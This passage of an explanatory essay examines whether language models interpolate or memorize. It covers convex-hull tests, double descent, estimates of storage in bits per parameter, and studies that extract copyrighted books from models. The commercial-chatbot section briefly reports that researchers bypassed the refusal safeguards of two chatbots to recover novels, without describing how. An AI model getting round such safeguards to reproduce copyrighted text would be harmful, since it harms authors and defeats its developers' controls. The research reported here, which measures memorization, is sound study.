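This version makes interpolation look easier than it is. The original theorem gives roughly the number of points needed before at least one is likely to fall inside the hull of the others. A hull that captures most new points needs far more. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number for a ball is about d^((d+1)/2) and derives the number for Gaussian data, which follow a bell curve in every direction. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) quotes the corresponding result for a cube.

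| How the points are spread | Points needed | In 30 dimensions | In 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | e^(d/2) | 3.3 million | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Evenly through a cube | 2.14^d | 8 billion | 10³³ |
| Evenly through a ball | d^((d+1)/2) | 8 × 10²² | 10¹⁰¹ |

The theorems describe what happens as d grows without limit, so the figures are rough, but the correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' argument. Even in the Gaussian case, 15 trillion points, one for each of DeepSeek V3's training tokens, would be enough for only about 60 dimensions, and large language models compute with vectors of several thousand dimensions.

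Real data are not spread evenly, so the researchers also tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger ones). They used only some of the pixels and measured the share of test images that lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as they used more pixels and was negligible long before they reached the whole image.

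However, pixels may be the wrong space. A trained network turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and tends to place images of the same kind together, so new images might fall inside the hull of the embeddings. To check, the researchers took embeddings of 512 numbers from ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers at random. For comparison, they did the same with random mixtures of the pixels.

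| Percentage of test images inside the hull, using 10 / 20 / 30 numbers | Random mixtures of pixels | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 / 12 / 0 | 95 / 52 / 14 |
| CIFAR | 89 / 41 / 15 | 92 / 21 / 0 |
| ImageNet | 81 / 48 / 22 | 90 / 26 / 1 |

Using more of the 512 numbers cannot raise these percentages, because a point inside the hull for all 512 is also inside the hull for any subset of them. The trained network put more digits inside the hull than the random mixtures did, but with 30 numbers it put fewer photographs inside. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull in a 64-dimensional space learned by a similar network.

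For raw text, no experiment is needed to show that any passage missing word for word from the training data lies outside the hull. A computer can represent a passage by writing, at each position, a 1 for the token that appears and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Where passages differ, their average has fractions instead of 1s and 0s, so no passage is an average of other passages. By this standard, a model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" extrapolates when it completes "The capital of France is".

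Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull does not predict whether a network will handle it correctly. Networks classify new images accurately although nearly all of these images lie outside the hull, so being outside cannot be what makes a network fail. The argument depends on inside cases being rare, because the researchers did not compare accuracy inside and outside the hull. It is a good reason to stop using the hull as a measure, but it does not show that networks extrapolate in any impressive sense, since nearly every new input counts as extrapolation under this definition.

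### Data on a curved surface

The usual reply is that real data occupy only a small part of the space they are in. Most grids of random pixels look like static. Photographs of a face differ in a limited number of ways, such as lighting and angle, so they lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A new photograph could then lie between old ones along that surface.

A circle shows why the hull misses this. It is a one-dimensional curve in two-dimensional space, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that any point on it lies outside the convex hull of all the others. If a thousand training points are evenly spaced around the circle, a new point midway between two of them falls outside the hull by about five millionths of the radius. The hull definition counts this as extrapolation, even though averaging the two neighbours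 gives almost exactly the new point.

Balestriero and colleagues sampled data from a one-dimensional curve that bends through more and more dimensions, and the number of points needed to keep new ones inside the convex hull still grew exponentially. When they kept the data within a flat four-dimensional space and enlarged the space around it, the number of points needed did not change. That number therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data, even when the data lie on a simple curve within it.

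The surface reply may mean that a network flattens the surface into a space of few dimensions, where new images fall inside the hull. The embedding results count against this, at least for the networks the researchers tested. The reply may instead mean only that a new image has close neighbours along the surface and that the network predicts from them. The hull tests don't rule this out, because a point can be outside the hull and still be very close to a training example.

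Yousefzadeh and Cao also warn against assuming that a point outside the hull is unlike the training data. In a dataset with only 23 features and more than a million samples, they found that a considerable share of new cases fell outside. They recommend finding the nearest point of the hull to each new case, then reporting the distance and which features account for it. This is more informative than reporting only whether the case is inside the hull. With categories, however, the nearest point may be a meaningless mixture, such as someone who is 20 per cent nurse, 50 per cent farmer and 30 per cent programmer. A mixture of tokens makes no more sense, so the method does not carry over easily to text.

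### Fitting every example exactly

Theorists often use "interpolation" to describe only how a network fits its training examples. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) defines it as fitting data exactly, even when the data are noisy. Textbooks long warned against this because a model with too many parameters fits chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones. Since a model with too few parameters misses real patterns, error on new data should fall and then rise as the number of parameters grows, forming a U-shaped curve.

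*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) found that the curve can turn down again. The researchers trained simple networks on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of adjustable weights. Error on new digits followed the U-shaped curve at first. At 10,000 weights, just enough to fit the training digits exactly, the model was useless for recognizing new ones. With more weights, the error fell again, below the bottom of the U. The researchers named this pattern double descent and also found it in ordinary two-layer networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees).

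Ten points on a graph illustrate their explanation. A curve with ten adjustable numbers, or weights, can usually pass through all ten points in only one way, and it may swing wildly between them. A curve with thousands of weights can pass through them in endless ways, some of them smooth. In these experiments, the researchers chose the exact fit with the smallest weights, which tends to be smooth. When they fitted ten points with 40 random features, the weights had a combined size of about 695. With 4,000 features, the combined size was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother. The idea that the usual way of training networks also favors small weights is a conjecture that fits the results.

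Researchers have since disputed how general the pattern is. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) cites a 2023 proposal that double descent may not be inherent to deep learning. This dispute doesn't make the old warning right, because Belkin and colleagues also point to networks that fit very noisy training data exactly and still do nearly as well as possible on new data.

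Fitting the training data exactly does not determine how a model handles new inputs. A lookup table and a program that adds can both fit every training sum, but only the program can answer new ones. Yousefzadeh makes a related argument that, with enough spare parameters, infinitely many models agree everywhere inside the hull and disagree outside it. Which model training produces depends on the training method, and the training error does not show which one it is.

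Large language models probably do not fit their pretraining data exactly anyway. To do so, a model would have to give almost every training token a probability close to 1, including tokens no reader could guess. Belkin and colleagues expect an exact fit to take about as many parameters as there are training examples, multiplied by the number of possible outputs. DeepSeek V3 has about 22 training tokens for every parameter, before any multiplication. It can still fit particular passages exactly, and further training on a small set of examples may produce an exact fit to that set. (Researchers have also tied double descent in language models to a measured limit on what the weights can store.)

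### When are two texts similar?

Millière and Buckner adopt the remaining sense of interpolation, which concerns coverage and depends on a measure of similarity. Similarity between texts can be measured in many ways. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but report different events. "A hound sank its teeth into him" shares almost no words with the first sentence but means nearly the same thing.

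Arithmetic has the same problem. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small language model to add numbers from 0 to 127, written as seven binary digits. In binary, 1 + 126 and 1 + 127 differ in only one digit, but their answers, 01111111 and 10000000, differ in all eight digits. A model that blended the answers to similar-looking questions would do badly here.

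There are 16,384 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers always withheld a quarter of them from training. They chose the quarter in three different ways:

- at random;
- as a block of similar-looking pairs, the 4,096 that differ in the fewest digits from one chosen pair, 85 and 42;
- as a block of neighbouring values, all pairs in which both numbers lie between 32 and 95.

They did the same for multiplication, then repeated the experiment with a decoder-only model, the design behind most current chatbots. The table shows the percentage of withheld problems that each model answered correctly.

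| Withheld pairs | Addition | Multiplication | Addition, decoder-only | Multiplication, decoder-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Similar-looking | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Neighbouring values | 93.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 | 80.6 |

Withholding similar-looking pairs from training barely lowered scores. Withholding neighbouring values lowered the original model's score by 4.6 to 6.3 points and the decoder-only model's by 18 to 19. Maltoni and Ferrara infer that the models convert digits into something like a quantity, calculate with it by fitting a smooth function, and convert the result back into digits. Withholding neighbouring values would then lower scores by leaving a gap in the values the function is fitted to, while withholding similar-looking pairs would still leave training examples with nearby values on every side.

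The sum 64 + 64, in the withheld block of neighbouring values, differs by only one digit from 0 + 64, which the model did train on, but the nearest training pair by value was 32 steps away. At the centre of the similar-looking block, 85 + 42 was close in value to 90 + 37, which was available for training, but it differed from every training pair in at least six digits. If the pairs are treated as points on a plane, 64 + 64 lies inside the hull of the training pairs, because the withheld block is a hole in the middle. If they are treated as strings of digits, every withheld pair lies outside the hull, including 64 + 64.

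The results rule out a plain lookup table, which would have failed on all the withheld pairs. A control experiment also suggests that memorizing was harder than learning to add. When the researchers replaced the answers with random digits, the model needed 1,000 passes through the data to learn 87.8 per cent of them, compared with fewer than 50 passes to learn addition. But the losses in accuracy are evidence that the model did not learn a fully general rule either. A model that added column by column and carried the 1 regardless of the other digits should have lost no accuracy in either block.

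The inference about quantities is less secure, because the numbers in the block of neighbouring values also share a pattern in their leading digits. In seven-digit binary, the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those that begin with 01 or 10. The models therefore never saw a pair in which both numbers began that way, whereas the similar-looking block left every combination of leading digits in the training data. A model that worked on digits but treated the leading digits as a group could therefore do badly on the missing pairs. Better evidence for quantities comes from inside the original addition model. When the researchers removed information about the size of the answer from one of its middle layers, accuracy fell from 100 to 0.13 per cent. Removing the same amount of information at random did not reduce accuracy.

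### What a test has to fix first

Of the three senses, only coverage gives a test that the interpolation account could pass or fail. If interpolation means coverage, the account predicts that accuracy will fall as similar training examples become scarce. The hull sense classifies practically every new input as extrapolation, and exact fitting can be checked on the training data alone. To test the coverage prediction, a researcher has to decide three things before looking at the results.

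1. The space. A sum can be a string of digits or a pair of quantities, and a sentence can be a string of tokens or a vector inside the model. Choosing the model's own vectors does not remove the choice. In the addition model, distances between vectors mostly followed the digits in the first decoder layer, the values in the third and the digits again in the last.
2. The distance. Even among strings of digits, one could count the digits that differ or give more weight to the leading ones. If there are several reasonable measures, it is best to name them all and choose test cases on which they disagree, as Maltoni and Ferrara did.
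3. The training set. Maltoni and Ferrara knew every pair their models had trained on, so they could create a gap and measure its effect, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial chatbots.

Unfamiliar problems are often harder too, so a fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with their distance from the training data. The random split controls for difficulty. The addition models got every withheld sum right when the training sums were scattered all around it, so their errors on the withheld block of neighbouring values must come from what was missing in training.

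## How much information the weights can hold

A model cannot answer from stored examples if its weights have no room for them. Eight billion weights at two bytes each can hold at most 16 gigabytes. The practical limit should be lower, because training adjusts the weights to improve predictions and does not pack data into them as a compression program would. Researchers have measured this practical limit by training small models on data whose exact information content they knew.

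### Separating memorization from generalization

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by counting the bits a model holds about its training data and subtracting those that come from knowing the general pattern. A model's ability to output a passage from its training data doesn't show that it memorized the passage. For example, if a training example asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer, a model that outputs the answer may have stored it or may have done the multiplication.

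Let X be the training data, M the trained model and R the process that generated the data. H(X) is the number of bits needed to describe the data, and H(X | M) is the number still needed by someone who already has the model. Then:

total information = H(X) − H(X | M)

unintended memorization = H(X | R) − H(X | M, R)

generalization = total information − unintended memorization

Someone who knows R knows the language, the rules of arithmetic and everything else the texts have in common, but not which texts are in the dataset. If M still shortens the description for that person, M must contain information about the particular examples.

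Entropy describes a random process, but in practice there is only one dataset and one trained model. Morris and colleagues therefore switch to Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to single strings, and estimate it from the code lengths that arithmetic coding would give. R is now a reference model that stands in for the true process. If the two models give a passage x the probabilities p_M(x) and p_R(x), its unintended memorization is:

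log₂(1/p_R(x)) − log₂(1/max(p_M(x), p_R(x)))

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 230, the measured memorization is zero, because the reference model alone gives the shorter code. The value of 2¹⁰⁰ adds almost nothing to the measure if the reference model can multiply, but otherwise it counts as memorized, even if the trained model computed it.

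### Random strings

Morris and colleagues avoided the need for a reference model by training on data with no pattern to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, picked independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. No model can predict a new sequence better than uniform guessing, so every bit a model saves in encoding a training sequence is a bit it has memorized.

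They trained models with GPT-2's design and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on datasets of many sizes. Small datasets fitted into the weights completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorized bits levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 sequences of 704 bits each. If you trained that model on a million sequences, it could hold on average only 25 bits of each.

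Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A fitted line gives 3.64 bits per parameter, the source of the often quoted figure of 3.6. Individual models at half precision (16 bits per weight) ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter and averaged 3.51. At full precision (32 bits per weight), the average was 3.83. Doubling the bits per weight therefore raised capacity by only 9 per cent, so most of the extra bits do not store training data.

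The plateau is evidence against the lookup table described in the first section, whose storage would grow with every new example. But its exact height depends on training time. Every run processed about two billion sequences, so a dataset of 35,700 sequences would have been repeated about 57,000 times. In one series of runs, datasets of four and eight million sequences were repeated only about 500 and 250 times, and the totals were about 18 and 45 per cent below the plateau. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have brought these totals up to the plateau. They also note that training may not find the best possible weights, so their figures are lower bounds on capacity.

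Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the experiment with a 2.2-million-parameter model already trained on Wikipedia text. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, by which point each doubling of the training time added only 2 to 4 per cent. As a control, they scored random sequences that the model had not seen. These averaged at most 0.25 memorized bits each, so the stored information came from the training sequences.

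### Real text and the choice of reference

Morris and colleagues then replaced the random strings with passages of 64 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, after removing duplicates. Unintended memorization rose with the size of the dataset until it approached the model's capacity, then fell as the dataset grew further. Log-loss on unseen text got worse as the data approached capacity and improved once the data exceeded it, which is the double descent described earlier. The researchers mention one possible explanation: a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, and shared information also helps with new text. (They call this shift grokking, which is a looser use of the word than usual.)

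The explanation is plausible, but double descent alone is weak evidence for it. Double descent also appeared with random strings, where there is nothing general to learn. A model that has memorized a few random strings makes confident but wrong predictions about new ones, so it does worse than uniform guessing. Once the data far exceed its capacity, its predictions become less confident and its loss falls back towards the loss from guessing. With real text, some of the improvement could have the same cause. A model has demonstrably learned regularities only if it does better than a baseline that uses no patterns, and language models clearly do so on ordinary text.

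The fall in memorization also depends on the reference model. The researchers used two:

- a model of the same size, trained on the entire dataset;
- an "oracle", the model with the lowest loss on the text, which may be much larger.

Suppose the trained model needs 210 bits to encode a passage, the same-size reference needs 230 and the oracle needs 190. The trained model has memorized 20 bits of the passage relative to the same-size reference and none relative to the oracle. The trained model may hold details of the passage that the oracle lacks, but the oracle still needs fewer bits because it predicts English better in general.

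Measured against the oracle, memorization first rose because a small model predicted its few training passages better than the oracle did, then fell as the small model became the worse predictor on average. Measured against the same-size reference, memorization must approach zero as the model's training set approaches the entire dataset, because the model and its reference become nearly the same. Both references may also have trained on the passages being measured, and anything they stored about those passages is not counted as memorization. The random-string results therefore measure capacity much more reliably than the text results measure how much memorized information a model loses when it generalizes.

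Models also memorize unevenly, which averages don't show. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on more English text than it could store, the most memorized passages were usually those with the rarest words. Seventeen of the top twenty contained stray text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage from its first token. But when the dataset was large enough, models given the first 32 tokens of a passage completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that the models completed the training passages by generalizing.

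### Why other estimates differ

| Estimate | What the models stored | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 0.1 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 1 to 500 million | 2 (1 with less training) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per name | Up to 0.3 million | 2.0 to 2.2 |
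| Song and Ye | Random labels | 5,550 to 20,700 | 0.8 |

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can hold. They generated people with random names and six attributes, such as date of birth, university and employer, and described each person in English sentences. The attributes come to 47.6 bits per person. In a population of ten million, each name adds about 4 more, which brings the total for the population to 516 million bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter and never more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 260 million parameters to store all ten million people.

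The figure is lower than 3.6 partly because Allen-Zhu and Li count only the information in the facts. Their models also had to learn the sentences containing those facts, which uses weights without adding to the count. Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. After further training on sample questions, however, the models could use the stored facts to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", whereas the random-string experiments tested only recall of a sequence.

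Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used facts made of three tokens instead of English sentences. The network had to predict the third token from the first two, and each person or thing had its own token. They searched for the smallest network that could learn every fact in a dataset without error, which is a stricter test than counting bits and giving credit for partly learned facts. They report that capacity grows exponentially with the network's width, but this leaves out the table that stores a vector for every token, so it does not imply that large models can hold vastly more than the other estimates suggest. In their largest experiment, the table held 99 per cent of the parameters. With all parameters counted, capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets and showed signs of levelling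 off.

The lowest estimate comes from Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. Their models had at most about 20,700 parameters and learned random labels for random inputs. A fitted line gives 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.830 if forced through zero. They used strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both discourage memorization. They also scored only one label of about 7 bits per example, whereas Morris and colleagues scored all 64 tokens of a sequence. Song and Ye did not measure how much each difference contributes, and they caution that their figures are not upper limits.

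The number of bits per parameter therefore varies with the data, the training and what the researchers count. Still, all of these estimates are well below the 16 or 32 bits that a weight occupies in a file. When training is long, they mostly lie between 2 and 4, except for the tiny models of Song and Ye.

### A corpus and a novel

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

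8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

Shared equally among the training tokens, this comes to

28.8 × 10⁹ / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.002 bits per token

The earlier calculation for DeepSeek V3 also used 15 trillion tokens, which compressed to about 4.1 terabytes, more than a thousand times the estimated capacity. An archive needs to store repeated text only once, but duplicates would have to make up more than 99.9 per cent of the corpus for the rest to fit.

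Even if every bit of the 16-gigabyte file stored training text, the file would still be about 250 times too small to hold the whole corpus. The weights therefore cannot be an archive of it, whichever estimate of capacity is right.

A single book, by contrast, would use very little of this capacity. If a novel of 440,000 characters needs 1 bit per character once the model knows English, storing it takes 440,000 bits, or 55 kilobytes, about 0.0015 per cent of the 3.6 gigabytes. In principle, the weights could hold 65,000 such novels if they held nothing else. That number falls to 36,000 at 2 bits per parameter and to over 14,000 at 0.8.

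An equal share of the capacity would give the novel only about 210 bits, enough for 210 of its characters. So a model can hold a whole novel only if it stores some texts in far more detail than others. The experiments above suggest that it stores more detail from texts that occur many times in the training data and texts with unusual wording. A low average per token is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular book is in the weights. Researchers have recovered long passages of some books from trained models.

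### From small models to large ones

The calculation for 8 billion parameters extrapolates from much smaller models. Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models of up to about 20 million parameters, 400 times smaller. They used larger models, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, to test a related prediction about how well a model's log-loss on a passage reveals whether the passage was in its training data. From the results for small models, they fitted a formula that predicts the success of this method from the ratio of capacity to dataset size. They measured success with an F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed passages. Here, a score of 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect.

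| Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The predictions are good at the ends and weaker in the middle. They support the assumption that capacity grows roughly in proportion to size, but they do not confirm the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. If every model held only 2 bits per parameter, fitting the formula would compensate for the difference and the predictions would be the same.

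More direct evidence comes from adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. Tan and colleagues trained adapters to memorize random strings on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The adapters stored 2.5 bits per trainable parameter on the smaller model and 2.0 on the larger one, and both figures were still rising when training stopped. However, the adapters had at most about a million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much all of a large model's weights can store together.

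The evidence for the largest models is only indirect. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts, many of them obscure. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about the same number of points, and newer models did not reliably score higher than older ones of the same size. These results are consistent with a limit set by the number of parameters, and they show no sign that storage stops growing in very large models. They can't be used to calculate bits per parameter, because the models were trained on different texts and Li did not control how often each fact appeared in them.

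Ordinary pretraining is also an inefficient way to store specific facts in the weights. Much of the text appears only a few times, and most of it doesn't help the model learn any given fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies that appeared 100 times with seven times as much text about people who hardly ever recurred, the models stored 20 times less about the useful biographies. When a special token marked the useful text, the reduction was only twofold. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that grammar and other structured knowledge take up most of the capacity, leaving far less for arbitrary facts than the number of parameters suggests. Larger models may partly compensate, because *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that they need fewer repetitions to memorize a sentence. For a large commercial model, then, 3.6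 bits per parameter is a reasonable guess at what the weights could store under ideal training, but it is probably well above what they hold about particular texts.

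## Recovering training text from trained models

A model's weights are far too small to hold its whole training text, but they may hold some passages word for word. Researchers look for these by extraction, which means getting a model to output a near-exact copy of a training passage. A match alone does not prove memorization, as Morris and colleagues point out, so an extraction test has to rule out that the model produced the passage just by being good at predicting English.

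### From a prefix to a probability

The standard test uses a 100-token passage from the training text. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and check whether it continues with the other 50 (about 38 words). In the simplest version, software always picks the most probable next token, and only an exact match counts.

This version misses many memorized passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given a prefix from the novel, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing the exact continuation. But picking the most probable token each time produced slightly different wording, which the simple test would count as a failure. Counting that wording and one other close variant as successes raises the chance to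 at least 35.8 per cent. On Wikipedia passages, accepting small differences raised the share that the researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

Nobody has to sample thousands of outputs to find the chance of an exact match. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token:

p = P(token₅₁ | token₁, …, token₅₀) × … × P(token₁₀₀ | token₁, …, token₉₉)

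Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 per cent. The total log-loss on the 50 tokens is then no more than 10 bits, and the model must give the correct tokens a probability of about 87 per cent on average. (The researchers let the model choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, which raises most of these probabilities slightly.)

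Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models can output training text verbatim, as Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recount in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Carlini and others later found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that a passage is easier to extract if it occurs many times in the training data or if the model is prompted with more of the text that precedes it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT. They could not see its training data, so they counted output as training text only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in a large collection that it had probably trained on. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

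### Why the test needs a control

A chatbot will repeat a passage you have just typed whether or not it was in the training data, so the repetition is not evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that serious methods for detecting memorization can have the same flaw. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

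To separate memorization from predictable wording, they ran the same test on similar text that the model should not have seen. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the end of OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. When asked for the next 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the older passages exactly, while the expected rate for unseen passages was 1.84 per cent. Predictable wording could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent figure comes from a single match, in a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

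A match of 50 tokens is thus good evidence of memorization, while a match of 10 is not. The control also accounts for the possibility that a model produces training text by luck, because it shows how much more likely the model is to produce training text than comparable new text.

### Two hundred books

Average rates of extraction are usually low, and some developers have cited them in court to argue that memorization is a rare bug. But an average over millions of passages is a poor measure of how much of any one book a model has memorized, so Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books separately on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors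 who were suing Meta.

They tested 100-token passages throughout each book, starting a new one every ten characters. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. The table gives the coverage of two books for three models trained on Books3, at three levels of probability.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
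|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

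*Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta, is more typical. Even at the lowest threshold, 0.1 per cent, both Llama models in the table covered less than 2 per cent of most books, but more than 10 per cent of many others. Llama 3.1 70B passed the test on only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*.

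Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B have nearly the same number of parameters, so capacity cannot explain why Llama 1 memorized a quarter of *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 nine tenths. The difference must come mostly from how Meta trained them. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

A longer prefix can reveal much more. With 50-token prefixes, the passages that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but with 800-token prefixes they covered nearly 80 per cent. To check that long prefixes do not make everything extractable, the researchers ran the same test on novels published in 2025, after the model's training. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the model reproduced only the copyright notice and popular quotations. None of the other passages, about 62,000 in all, had a probability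 as high as 10⁻¹⁵, so even the most predictable took about 50 bits to encode, compared with the limit of 10 for extraction.

These tests use text from the book as the prefix, so they recover it only in short pieces. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers also tried to generate the whole book from its first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used about 100 lines of general-purpose code that tracks several likely continuations and discards the worst. After the opening, the code added only the model's own output to the input, except for the next chapter heading, which it inserted whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The six-token opening and the code are too small to contain a novel, so nearly all of the wording must have come from the weights.

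### Passages a model only half remembers

Many passages fall between these extremes. In their paper on controls, Cooper and colleagues matched four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the later books, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in the new *Hunger Games* novel, and used the most probable remaining passage in each as a baseline. A passage from the older book counted as memorized if it was more probable than this baseline. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorized almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

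The baseline probabilities were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, you would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, you could expect to recover only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or at least 18.7 per cent with small differences. The researchers therefore propose to call a passage extractable only if its probability exceeds the baseline and it appears within a realistic number of attempts.

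The rest of the memorized text is the closest thing in these measurements to a blurred copy. The weights make its wording far more probable than the wording of an unseen novel, but not probable enough for the model to reproduce it intact. Some of this difference may come from knowing the story rather than the sentences, since a model that had seen only reviews of *The Da Vinci Code* would also predict its text somewhat better than the text of an unknown thriller. A single control book cannot rule this out. But 55.6 per cent of the novel still counts as memorized when the threshold is 100,000 times higher, so knowledge of the plot is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

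### Commercial chatbots

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and some also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract text from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The only text they supplied from each book was a short piece of its opening. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appear in the output in the right order, in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words.

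| Model | Recall of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (%) | Longest block (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, while the other two did so without this step. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the settings differed and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 per cent, about 3,200 words, mostly reflects where it stopped. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter.

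Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments on 11 books still in copyright recovered no more than 10 per cent. As a control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of them could continue its opening even approximately. But all four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3, which weakens the control. The length of the recovered blocks is better evidence, since no model could compose thousands of consecutive words of an existing novel by chance.

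### After further training

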